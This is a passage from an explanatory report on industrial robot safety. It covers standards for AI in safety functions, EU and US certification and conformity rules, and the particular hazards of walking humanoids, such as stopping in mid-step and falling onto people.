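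A conventional supervisor can also restrict what the AI may command. A learned controller might be free to choose any path for an arm, provided that separate safety functions limit the arm's speed and keep it inside a set space. This limits how serious the AI's errors can be, even if no one understands what caused them.

### What the technical documents ask for

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in a machine that conventional safety functions protect, and as a tool for developing safety functions. Huang and colleagues' system includes the third use, because a language model translates written safety rules into conditions that a computer can check. A mistranslated rule would be a systematic error that both channels would apply. However, an engineer can read and correct the rule before the robot runs, but cannot do the same with a neural network's judgement of a live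 image.

The report notes that established functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It proposes classifying each case by the kind of AI technology and how directly the AI affects safety. If a developer cannot show that a learned system meets existing standards, the report splits the system into three stages, broadly collecting data, learning from them and producing outputs. The developer then chooses which properties matter at each stage and sets acceptance criteria for them. Its architecture section covers the measures described above, including supervision within safe limits, switching to a fallback, and redundancy with diverse methods.

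In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, two experts from IFA criticised the draft report. They pointed out that its levels of use ignore how dangerous the machine is. They also objected that it sorts AI technologies by whether they can meet functional safety standards, even though it was written because those standards do not address AI. They considered its account of the specific weaknesses of AI systems a better basis for judging risk.

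TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no binding requirements, as the certification company Nemko Digital explains. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, the British entry for the original proposal, the new document is needed because existing standards do not fully address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industry to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for the first part, adds that developers should use the document together with the applicable functional safety standards, so it would not replace performance levels. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. NVIDIA reports that it convenes the work on TS 22440,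 so a company that sells hardware for AI safety functions is helping to lead the writing of the rules for them.

Guidance specific to machinery is thinner. An ISO report on machine learning in machinery does not cover AI-based safety sensors and control systems, according to the Estonian standards body EVS (2022). According to EFFRA's *Functional Safety of Artificial Intelligence for Machinery Applications*, a US report on the subject was still under development at the end of 2025. Until such documents are finished, a firm that uses a learned detector for a safety function has to convince an assessor with its own argument that the detector is reliable enough. European law sets further conditions for safety components that learn.

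## Who certifies a robot, and what does the certificate cover?

In the European Union and the United States, no public authority approves an industrial robot before a factory starts using it. Firms mostly assess and vouch for their own products, and independent testers examine particular parts. A certificate is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know who issued it and which part of the installation it covers.

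### One arm, several signatures

The bracket-picking arm from the earlier example would have several documents by the time it reached a European factory. The rules come from the Machinery Directive of 2006, which the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces on 20 January 2027. Both laws divide the work in broadly the same way.

EU law, like the standard, treats the arm as partly completed machinery when it leaves its maker. The maker assesses the risks, compiles technical documentation, writes assembly instructions and signs a declaration of incorporation. The declaration states that the arm meets the legal safety requirements relevant at that stage. It does not cover anything that depends on the finished machine, such as whether the gripper could crush a hand against the tray.

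The integrator becomes the legal manufacturer of a complete machine by adding the gripper, safeguards and program. A factory that builds a cell for its own use is also the legal manufacturer. The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment to show that the machine meets the law's essential health and safety requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking before first use and keeps the documents for at least ten years.

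For most machines, including ordinary robot cells, the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself. The CE marking is therefore the manufacturer's own statement, and an outside tester may never have seen the machine.

Outside testers examine some of the parts. An arm's maker may hire a testing company to check the arm's safety functions, though the law does not require it. Makers of light curtains and safety controllers may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards (those the EU has cited in its Official Journal for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do such assessments.

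| Who signs | Document | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's maker | Declaration of incorporation | The arm, without a tool or task | The gripper, brackets, tray and site |
| Light curtain's maker | Declaration of conformity, sometimes backed by a notified body's certificate | The curtain as a product | Where the integrator mounts it |
| Testing company | Certificate for a named product and standard | The design or sample it examined | Everything the product is later connected to |
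| Integrator | Declaration of conformity and CE marking | The finished cell in its intended use, including foreseeable misuse | Later changes that nobody planned for |

### What the integrator checks on site

The arm's maker cannot test the bracket cell, so the integrator has to. The integrator measures force and pressure at the tray, and the stopping time with the real gripper and load. The integrator then triggers every safeguard to confirm that the arm stops, and records the safety settings.

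The 2025 edition of Part 2 gives more guidance on which functions to check. Matthias Umbreit, a member of the committees behind the standard, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that an annex lists almost every conceivable safety function with a default reliability grade. The defaults are PL d for a protective stop and PL c for an emergency stop. An integrator who departs from a default must do a more extensive risk assessment and document it.

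The new edition also requires a safe "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift, partly to keep operators from using the emergency stop as an off switch. In the bracket cell, the integrator would check that the arm halts without dropping its load.

### What a change sets off

Any change that could affect safety sends the firm back to the risk assessment. Only some changes also require a new conformity assessment. The Machinery Regulation calls these "substantial modifications", and a change has to meet several conditions to count as one:

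- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The remedy is either a guard or protective device that requires changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change becomes the manufacturer and takes on all of a manufacturer's duties. If a factory's own technicians convert the bracket cell, the factory has to assess it and sign a new declaration. The table applies the definition to five possible changes.

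| Change to the bracket cell | What the firm checks again | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to a second gripper that the original assessment covered | That the settings for this gripper are active | No |
| Brackets with sharper edges, with the arm slowed to compensate | Force and pressure at every possible contact | No, if the existing safety functions are enough |
| A blade in place of the gripper, with a new laser scanner wired into the safety controller | The whole risk assessment, the stopping time, the separation distance and the scanner's stop function | Yes |
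| An update to the arm's safety software | Every safety function that the update affects, and the recorded version and checksum | Only if the update raises a risk and the remedy meets the last condition |
| The same cell moved next to a wall | Places where the arm could trap someone, and nearby walkways | Only if the remedy meets the last condition |

An integrator can save the customer trouble by assessing expected changes in advance. If the original assessment covers three grippers and a range of speeds, switching between them does not legally count as a modification.

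Software is harder to keep track of, because the arm's maker may issue an update for a cell whose legal manufacturer is the integrator. The Regulation therefore requires a machine to identify the software it needs to run safely and to collect evidence of any intervention in that software. The log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. An inspector can then check whether a cell still runs the software that was assessed.

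### The standard's place in EU law

The European Commission listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 in the Official Journal on 7 September 2026 (*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015*, 2026). An integrator who follows them can presume that a robot cell meets the legal requirements they cover. Umbreit notes that the listing had been in doubt because of the Malamud ruling, in which the EU's top court found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards. ISO sells its standards, so the ruling raised a copyright problem.

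The citation applies only to the old Directive, and the same decision repeals the whole list of harmonised standards when the Directive ends on 20 January 2027. The presumption of conformity will last about four and a half months unless the Commission cites the standards again under the new Regulation.

Without a citation, ISO 10218 would still be the obvious basis for a robot cell. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take account of the state of science and technology. But the manufacturer could not rely on the presumption of conformity and would have to show that its solution meets the law. The consequence is more serious for a light curtain, because its maker must hire a notified body if there is no suitable harmonised standard.

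After the changeover, dealers may go on selling machines that were already on the market under the Directive. But a cell that an integrator completes in February 2027 has to meet the Regulation, even if the arm inside it was sold a year earlier.

A national authority that finds that a machine endangers people must require the manufacturer to remove the risk, withdraw the machine or recall it, even if the machine complies with every rule.

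### Safety components that learn

The Regulation requires an outside assessment for six categories of product, whatever standards the maker follows. According to the European Parliament's summary of the list, one category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machinery with such a system built in, for which the notified body assesses only the learning system.

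The maker can choose one of three procedures. The notified body can examine a design, after which the maker declares that each copy matches it. The body can instead audit the maker's quality system or examine every unit.

The Regulation also requires a learning machine to stay within its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during learning, if the change could create a hazard. In the bracket cell, a camera system could learn to recognise a new uniform, but it could not learn to delay the arm's stop. The system must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the firm keeps this data for a year.

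The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Makers train most person detectors during development and freeze them before sale. A literal reading of the term excludes these frozen detectors, though they have the same blind spots from their training data as detectors that keep learning.

A frozen detector sold separately would still fall under the rule for devices that detect people. Its maker would probably also need a notified body, because no harmonised standard for AI in machinery existed as of August 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. An integrator that builds the same detector into its own cell without selling it separately might fall under neither rule. The outcome would then depend on who packaged the software, which has little to do with the danger to workers.

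### Psychological stress

The Regulation also covers harm that force sensors can't measure. An arm that stays within every speed and pressure limit may still stress the person next to it, for example by swinging past their face all day.

The old Directive already required manufacturers to minimise the operator's physical and psychological stress. The Regulation keeps this duty and links it to specific design principles, such as avoiding a work rate set by the machine and avoiding monitoring that demands long concentration. Where relevant, a machine designed to act with some autonomy must also respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is going to do and why. The Regulation's rules on moving parts now mention psychological stress from interacting with the machine as well as the risk of contact. Manufacturers must adapt their prevention of both to whether people only share a space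 with the machine or interact with it.

For the bracket cell, this could mean letting the operator call for the next batch instead of keeping pace with the arm, and using a light to show which way the arm will move next. Predictable movement probably helps too. The experimental controllers that let an arm swerve around people may work against this, because a worker cannot easily anticipate where the arm will go.

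A manufacturer can show that a robot's grip stays below 140 N, but the Regulation sets no measurable limit for stress. For an ordinary robot cell, the manufacturer also assesses its own design. The duty to address stress gives inspectors and workers' representatives grounds to question a design, but it will be hard to enforce until a standard describes how to assess stress.

### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

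The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas including risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. An AI system that keeps a robot away from people could have come under both this law and the Machinery Regulation.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The move was meant to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus sets the same date for the Act's high-risk rules on AI in other regulated products, so machinery does not get a longer delay.

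In the meantime, a maker that follows harmonised standards under the AI Act may presume that its system meets the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. The amended wording appears in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

According to EUROGIP, manufacturers benefit because they should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The digital rights group EDRi, in *AI Omnibus deal*, objected to moving AI in machinery out of the general rules, as part of what it called a rollback of safeguards.

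The Commission has not yet written the requirements that will determine how much protection workers lose. By law, they must reflect the AI Act's requirements and keep the level of protection consistent, which limits how far the Commission can weaken protection. From January 2027, a safety component that learns will have to be assessed by a notified body, but until the Commission's requirements apply, no detailed legal requirements will cover matters such as its training data.

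### The United States: duties on the employer

The United States has no equivalent of the CE marking for robots, and OSHA has no rule written specifically for them, though its general machinery rules apply. For hazards that no specific rule covers, OSHA relies on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that cause or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

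To enforce the general duty clause, OSHA has to show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible remedy was available. The national standard ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the US adoption of ISO 10218:2025, is useful evidence that the industry recognised a hazard and that a feasible remedy existed. If a fast arm crushed a worker against a wall, for example, the employer could hardly argue that nobody in the industry knew of the hazard, because the standard describes it and explains how to prevent it.

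R15.06 remains voluntary. Departing from it is not in itself an offence, and OSHA can still find violations at a company that follows it. The general duty clause applies to the employer, not the firm that sold the robot. Makers and integrators are held responsible mainly through contracts and lawsuits, as Litton was after the death at the Ford plant.

In US law, independent testing mostly concerns electrical safety. OSHA recognises private laboratories, called nationally recognized testing laboratories (NRTLs), to test and certify products against particular published standards, but does not test or approve the products itself. Its electrical rules generally require equipment approved by one of these laboratories, though they allow some alternatives.

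A laboratory can certify a product design, and the maker may then put the laboratory's mark on every unit. It can also do a field evaluation, inspecting equipment where a customer has installed it. A field evaluation suits machines built in small numbers, but its result does not apply to other sites.

### What the laboratory approved in Agility's case

In *Beyond the Hype*, Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its humanoid robot Digit had passed a field evaluation at an e-commerce customer's fulfillment centre. Agility says such evaluations check on site for possible mechanical, shock and interaction hazards, and are meant to show that equipment meets established safety standards and the general duty clause.

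Agility overstated the result when it concluded that Digit had become "regulatory-approved", because the laboratory that did the field evaluation is not a regulator and evaluated only one installation. Agility itself notes that field evaluations are site-specific. It did not name the laboratory, the customer or the standard the laboratory used, and it published no measurements.

The approval also includes little about working next to people. In March 2025, eight months earlier, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said at the Mobile World Congress that no humanoid was certified to work outside a protected area. ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* reports that Johnson blamed both the technology and regulators, and expected Agility to demonstrate robots outside a work cell later that year.

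*Built for the Real World*, which Agility Robotics published around the launch of NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics in June 2026, states that every humanoid the company has deployed in the field works behind physical barriers. The Digit approved in the field evaluation therefore worked behind a barrier too. The evaluation is evidence that one installation, including its barrier, satisfied an independent inspector. It does not show that Digit can detect a person and stop in time, or that it would fall safely. A draft standard for balancing robots is meant to address some of these questions.

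### How buyers misread certificates

A "certified cobot" is usually an arm with safety functions that a testing company has examined. The certificate may show that the arm reliably enforces a speed limit, but the integrator still has to choose the right limit for the tool and the task. ISO does not issue certificates, so a buyer should ask which company did, which part and edition of the standard the certificate names, and which configuration of the arm it covers.

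A claim that a whole robot cell is "ISO 10218 compliant" is often based on the arm's compliance with Part 1, but the cell needs its own assessment under Part 2. Even that assessment may not show that the cell meets the force and pressure limits, which are in a non-binding annex, so a buyer who expects contact between people and the robot should also ask for the measurements. The UK government (2026), whose machinery rules derive from the EU's, warns that following a basic, general standard such as ISO 12100 is not enough to ensure that a machine meets the legal requirements.

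Lists of standards in advertising can also look like certificates. Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* puts the laboratory's approval next to six standards, including ISO 10218, that the company has "built Digit to comply with". The approval came from an outside inspection, while the list describes the company's own design aims.

A component certificate is the easiest kind to mistake for approval of the whole machine, because it may come from a respected laboratory and carry a high grade. A light curtain can have a valid PL e certificate and still fail to protect anyone if the integrator mounts it 600 mm from an arm whose stopping time requires 928 mm. The notified body number that follows the CE marking on some machines can mislead in the same way. On a machine with a built-in learning safety system, it may mean that the body assessed only that system.

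## Why do rules written for robot arms not fit walking humanoids?

A robot arm bolted to the floor becomes safe when its control system cuts the power, because the brakes close and the arm stays where it is. Light curtains, distance formulas and emergency stops all depend on this. A walking humanoid collapses when it loses power, and it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

### A safe state that needs power

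Researchers at Siemens call this problem the fail-passive gap. Fixed arms, cobots and driverless carts are fail-passive, meaning they reach a safe state by losing energy. A balancing robot's safe state is standing still, which it can maintain only while its sensors, computer, motors and battery keep working. Ding and colleagues, who described the gap in August 2026, therefore treat a failure of the balancing software as a hazard in its own right. A sensor fault can topple the robot even after it has stopped.

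Locking a walking humanoid's joints doesn't keep it upright, for the same reason that a shop mannequin frozen in mid-stride would tip over. Prather and Keller (2025) write in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, that a humanoid with every joint braked must be assumed to be unstable.

The IEEE group also considers performance levels a poor fit for balance, because these levels suit parts that break at random. A robot can fall even when its balance controller works exactly as designed, because somebody bumped into it or the floor was slippery. The group thinks a success rate under stated conditions would describe balance better. It points to ISO 21448, a car industry standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction.

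### Where the certified equipment ends

Ding and colleagues wanted to find out which part of a humanoid work cell nobody can certify, so they built as much of the cell as possible from certified components. A Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall, picked up a one-inch cube and put it down at two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most of the edge of the 3 m by 1.5 m workspace, and a light curtain guarded the one open side.

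When something interrupted the curtain or someone pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop command over a wireless link built for safety messages. A program on the robot's onboard computer then told the walking software to halt and stand. The robot could not resume until a person reset the system. The G1 could also stop for obstacles using a laser sensor, but the team left this feature out of the safety argument because its reliability was unknown.

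In Siemens's emergency-stop calculation for ordinary machines, two contactors cut the power. In the humanoid cell, the robot's computer and the manufacturer's balancing software take their place. The computer is not safety-rated and the balancing software has no established failure rate, so the failure probabilities cannot be added up, and Ding and colleagues claim no performance level for the complete system.

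The team did produce a time for each step between a person breaking the beam and the robot standing still.

| Step | Time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | configured |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms | measured |
| Wireless link carries the command | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | measured; limit configured |
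| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | measured |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | measured on video |

The slowest times add up to about 1.1 s if the wireless link behaves normally. A person moving at 1,600 mm/s, the approach speed in ISO 13855, covers about 1.8 m in that time. However, the link has a watchdog timer that stops the robot only if no valid message arrives within 192 ms, so a command could take almost that long without triggering it. Including the watchdog limit raises the worst case to about 1.3 s, during which the person covers 2.0 m.

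Neither distance includes the allowance for a person reaching through the curtain or for the robot moving towards it. A robot that walked towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s for the whole 1.3 s would add about 0.6 m. Even without these additions, the required distance is longer than the short side of the workspace, so either the curtain must stand well outside the workspace or the robot must stay at the far end. A faster curtain or controller would barely shorten the distance, because the robot takes at least about four-fifths of the time to stop.

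To test a loss of communication, the team switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the wired connection and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials, the G1 reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s without falling. Ding and colleagues consider this consistent with their time budget, although the watchdog limit and the slowest measured stop add up to only 1.2 s.

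Twelve trials can't show that falls are rare. If the robot fell in 22% of such stops, it would still complete twelve in a row without falling about one time in twenty. The team had also planned 20 to 30 trials each for a person breaking the curtain while the robot walked, picked up the cube or put it down, and for emergency stops. They report no results for these, and they don't report how far the robot travels while stopping from different speeds or how often the system stops it for no reason.

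### Why stopping in mid-step is harder

A humanoid with both feet on the ground has a wide base and can brake quickly. While one leg swings forward, the robot stands on a single foot and its body is usually moving past that foot. If it froze then, it would topple, so it has to finish the step before stopping.

Engineers work out where the foot must land from the capture point, the spot on the floor where the robot has to step in order to come to rest. The simplest model treats the robot as a single mass that moves at speed v and stays at a constant height z. The capture point then lies ahead of the mass by

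d = v × √(z / g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). For a mass at a height of 0.8 m, d is 14 cm at a walking speed of 0.5 m/s and 29 cm at 1 m/s. If the capture point falls under the foot the robot is standing on, the robot can stop where it is. Otherwise it needs at least one more step, and its leg can swing only so fast. The shortest possible stopping time therefore depends on the phase of the step, and the separation distance has to allow for the worst phase.

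Harder braking shortens a robot arm's stop until the brakes reach their limit. But an abrupt halt can push a humanoid beyond what its balance controller can correct, so a stop meant to protect a person can make the robot fall. Ding and colleagues conclude that a humanoid should stop as fast as it can without losing its balance, and they find no equivalent trade-off in the machinery standards.

An interruption can also leave the task in an uncertain state, for example with a part half gripped. A firm can design an arm's gripper to hold on when the power fails, but a humanoid must also keep its balance while holding the part.

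### Predicting whether a stop would work

If the outcome of a stop depends on the moment, the robot could check continuously whether it would survive a stop right now. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate this. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, worked as follows:

1. They fixed one stopping behaviour, in which the robot moves to a standing posture with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position.
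2. They recorded a G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and released it.
3. For many moments in the recordings, they put a simulated robot into the same state and triggered the stop. They labelled the moment unsafe if the robot fell or hit anything.
4. They trained the network on these labels to estimate the probability that a stop would succeed. When the estimate drops below a threshold, the monitor triggers the stop itself, before the situation gets worse.
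5. They then collected more examples from the stretches where the network had been wrong, and trained it again.

On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments but would have raised a false alarm in 30.0% of the safe ones.

The threshold sets the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. In simulation, one setting caught 99.4% of unsafe moments but accepted only 62% of safe ones, while a more lenient setting caught 81.5% and accepted 98.9%. Sun and colleagues prefer a cautious setting, since a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm. That would be an easy choice for an arm, which only loses time when it stops unnecessarily, but a humanoid risks falling each time.

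The experiment is also less about falling than its subject suggests. About a third of the moments sampled from the real robot's recordings were unsafe, typically because an arm would hit something during the stop while the legs stayed put, according to the team. The stopping behaviour ignored the surroundings, so the monitor mostly learned where the arms would collide with the conveyor.

When the team raised the floor's friction in the simulation, the share of unsafe moments that the monitor caught also dropped, from 88.8% to 74.7%. Feet that normally slip a little gripped the floor instead, and the robot tipped over their edges. Laying rubber matting in a factory could therefore make the monitor less reliable, even if the robot stayed the same.

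Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor's detection rate of above 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2. But that rate comes from simulation, and on the real robot the monitor missed about one unsafe moment in seventeen. SIL 2 also allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a robot got into an unsafe state once an hour and the monitor missed 0.6% of these, it would miss one about every 160 hours. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, argued more convincingly five months later that such a tool can reduce the risk but does not provide a certifiable failure rate.

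### What a fall does to a person nearby

The IEEE group collected data on more than 160 humanoid models, which averaged 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight. All but two makers cover their robots in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

A humanoid robot of average size releases about 530 joules when it falls over, if its weight is spread evenly from head to foot. The arm that was allowed to strike a hand at 1.35 m/s carried 13.6 joules of kinetic energy, about a fortieth as much.

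The next table roughly estimates how such a fall would reach a person, modeling the robot as a rigid post that tips over from a lean of 5 degrees. A real robot's knees buckle and its arms may strike first, so the figures show only the scale of the problem.

| Distance from the robot's feet to the person | Height at which the top of the robot hits | Speed of the top | Time since the fall began |
|---|---|---|---|
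| 0.5 m | 1.55 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.7 s |
| 1.0 m | 1.29 m | 3.1 m/s | 0.9 s |
| 1.5 m | 0.64 m | 5.4 m/s | 1.1 s |

A falling humanoid would hit someone standing half a metre away in the face or neck, and someone a metre away in the chest. ISO/TS 15066 allows no blow to the face, however brief. If the robot falls like a rigid post, the effective mass at its top is a third of its total mass, here 22 kg. For that mass, the speed formula in ISO/TS 15066 permits 0.47 m/s against the chest, and the robot would be moving nearly seven times as fast. The same formula predicts a force of about 1,900 N, compared with a limit of 280 N, though it was not designed for impacts this hard.

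The danger continues after the impact, because even a quarter of the robot's weight resting on someone's chest exerts about 160 N, more than the 140 N limit for lasting contact.

The simplest protection is to keep people at a distance. As an illustration, Prather and Keller describe a zone around the robot with a radius equal to the robot's height, extended in the direction it is moving. For an average humanoid standing still, the zone is a circle of 8.3 square metres, nearly twice the floor area of the Siemens cell. People would have to stay out of it even when the robot had stopped, whereas a worker can safely step up to a stopped arm with a harmless tool.

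The group also sorts robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

- **Level 0:** The power goes off everywhere at once.
- **Level 1:** Brakes absorb the robot's energy.
- **Level 2:** The robot curls up, which makes it smaller and covers its hard edges, whatever is around it.
- **Level 3:** The robot looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe state. In a stricter version, it keeps enough power in its joints to do this even if the main supply fails.
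- **Level 4:** The robot always moves in such a way that a sudden collapse would not endanger anyone, for example by leaning away from people.

Level 4 is closest to how a robot arm stays safe, because nothing has to work after the failure. It is also very restrictive, since a walking robot leans forward and may have people on both sides.

Sitting or kneeling down is a more practical compromise, and Agility has given its humanoid Digit a sitting response. A robot that halves the height of its centre of mass before losing its balance also halves the energy of the remaining fall. Once it rests stably on the floor, the power can go off as it would in an arm, so the robot depends on its balance controller only while getting down, whereas the Siemens robot, which stopped by standing, depended on it indefinitely. But getting down requires time, free floor space and working motors, so it doesn't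 protect anyone if the battery fails suddenly.

Equipment outside the control system can help too. Prather and Keller mention air bags, soft surfaces, a low centre of gravity and overhead gantries in hazardous areas. A gantry that holds the robot up would prevent most falls, but it would confine it to a fixed track and remove much of the reason for giving it legs.

### Contact all over the body

Apart from the risk of falling, a humanoid would have to meet contact limits in ordinary work, and the IEEE group considers it completely unknown what those limits should be. The existing limits are for single arms on a stable base. They also apply to planned collaboration, in which the integrator knows roughly which parts of the robot might touch whom, whereas a humanoid can meet a bystander anywhere in a building. Prather and Keller warn that treating the existing limits as universal would amount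 to skipping the risk assessment.

Some contacts have no force limit, including pressure on a person's foot, because the Mainz pain study did not test feet. This matters little for a robot arm, but an average humanoid standing on one foot puts about 650 N on whatever is under it.

Testing would also take much longer, because a humanoid has elbows, knees, hips and two hands, and it can squeeze a person between its own arms. Kirschner and colleagues needed 0.87 hours per combination of contact point and body part. At that rate, an assessor who chose twenty contact points and three body parts would need about 52 hours, and would have to repeat the tests after a change to the robot's behaviour.

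Pushing against a person also affects the robot's balance. An arm is bolted to the floor, while a humanoid is held up only by its feet. Suppose a 66 kg robot stands with its centre of mass 12 cm in front of its heels. A steady push of about 65 N at a height of 1.2 m is enough to tip it backwards if it does not react. That is less than half the 140 N that a robot may exert on a person's chest. To push harder, the robot has to lean in, and if the person then steps aside, it may fall forward.

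A touch-sensitive skin, like the one Rustler and colleagues put on a UR10e arm, could at least locate the contact. This is more useful on a humanoid than on an arm, because the forces of walking pass through the joints at every step and can mask a light touch. But there is no agreed limit to compare the skin's readings with, and stopping may be the wrong response while the robot is on one leg. If the robot falls onto a person, the skin detects it only on contact, which is too late.

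People may also come closer to humanoids than they should. The IEEE group surveyed experts and laypeople on how people react to humanoids and received fifty responses. The most common view was that a human-like appearance leads people to overestimate what a robot can do, including how well it notices them and how safe it is to stand beside. The survey gathered opinions, so it does not show how often this happens.

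### The first standard for robots that balance

Existing standards do not fully cover walking humanoids, according to BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the British entry for a proposed standard that would fill the gap. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes them. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, on personal care robots, does not apply to industrial settings. A separate standard for industrial mobile robots, which ISO is also drafting, excludes them too.

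The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". According to ISO, these robots need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, with or without arms. The standard applies only in industrial environments, defined as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A warehouse would normally qualify, but a home or a shop open to customers would not.

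Several of the standard's exclusions matter for humanoids. It does not cover robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, although a remotely steered humanoid falls just as hard as an autonomous one. It also excludes hazards from extreme climates, such as those in freezers, and from dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acids.

As in ISO 10218, Part 1 covers the robot alone and a planned Part 2 will cover integration, though ISO says only that it will develop Part 2 separately. Until Part 2 is published, an integrator would have no dedicated rules for deciding how far from people a humanoid must stay in a particular factory, even with Part 1 in force.

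Work on Part 1 began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a parts supplier that sits on the working group. By June 2026, ISO had sent a committee draft to its members for consultation, and public listings show no later step. Once the committee agrees, the text becomes a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the members that vote, and then goes to a final vote under the same rule (ISO, 2026). On the original timetable, Part 1 would appear in mid-2028.

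European bodies are preparing to adopt the text. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* gives 9 January 2026 as the start of the European version, and ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1*, the Serbian entry, links it to the Machinery Regulation. If the European Commission cites the finished standard, robots that meet it will be presumed to comply with the Regulation's requirements it covers. But the Regulation applies from January 2027, so for at least a year and probably longer, makers of humanoids will have to show compliance without that presumption.

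### What the IEEE group and China propose

The IEEE group wants tests to come first. It points out that no published test methods show whether a balance function works, so each manufacturer bears the whole burden of proof. It proposes pushing a standing robot and measuring the force it withstands, walking it over uneven ground, loading it with different weights, and knocking it over on purpose to record the impact and how it comes to rest. Safety standards could then set pass marks for each test. The standards body ASTM would lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures, and ISO on safety limits.

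Prather and Keller concede that the possible combinations of task, floor and disturbance far outnumber the tests anyone could write. Passing a test shows that a robot can do a task safely but doesn't guarantee that it will. They therefore also want standards for validating the control software, for example by checking that it predicts the robot's balance throughout a planned movement. Combining the two is sensible, but validating the software is much harder than testing the robot, because balance controllers increasingly rely on learned behaviour that engineers can't easily inspect.

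China is moving faster, with a broader set of standards. In February 2026, a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presented a national standard system for humanoid robots and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls a physical body. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) says the system covers the whole industrial chain and life cycle in six parts, including common foundations, computing and limbs. In August, the ministry proposed a draft guideline that aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). These would include ways to grade a robot's abilities and a unique identifier for each machine.

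MIIT's most recent step was a notice dated 2 December, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). It invites comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for nine mandatory national standards, including one on the electrical safety of humanoids. The nine also include standards for mechanical safety and ethical design, according to the Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). The planned ethics standard would require a robot to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact.

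Unlike an ISO standard, a mandatory national standard binds every manufacturer selling in China. The notice is a request for comments on the plan to write these standards, so any binding requirements on falls and stopping will come later.

The three efforts also define their scope differently. The Chinese guideline defines humanoids by their human-like form and their ability to carry out complex tasks autonomously. The IEEE group declined to define humanoids because every list of features proved too narrow or too loose. It recommends classifying all robots by what they can do and where they work. ISO's criterion is whether the robot needs active control to stay upright.

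ISO's criterion best matches the hazard to people nearby. A robot with a human-like torso on a wide wheeled base may count as a humanoid in China, but it stays upright when the power fails, so an ordinary stop can work. A four-legged inspection robot doesn't look like a person, but it may collapse if it loses power mid-stride.

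## How are humanoids being used in factories?

At the end of 2026, a small number of factories and warehouses use humanoids to carry bins, boxes and metal parts, without waiting for the standard on balancing robots. The best-documented of these humanoids, Agility Robotics' Digit, works behind physical barriers because it cannot detect people.

### Paid work, pilots and prototypes

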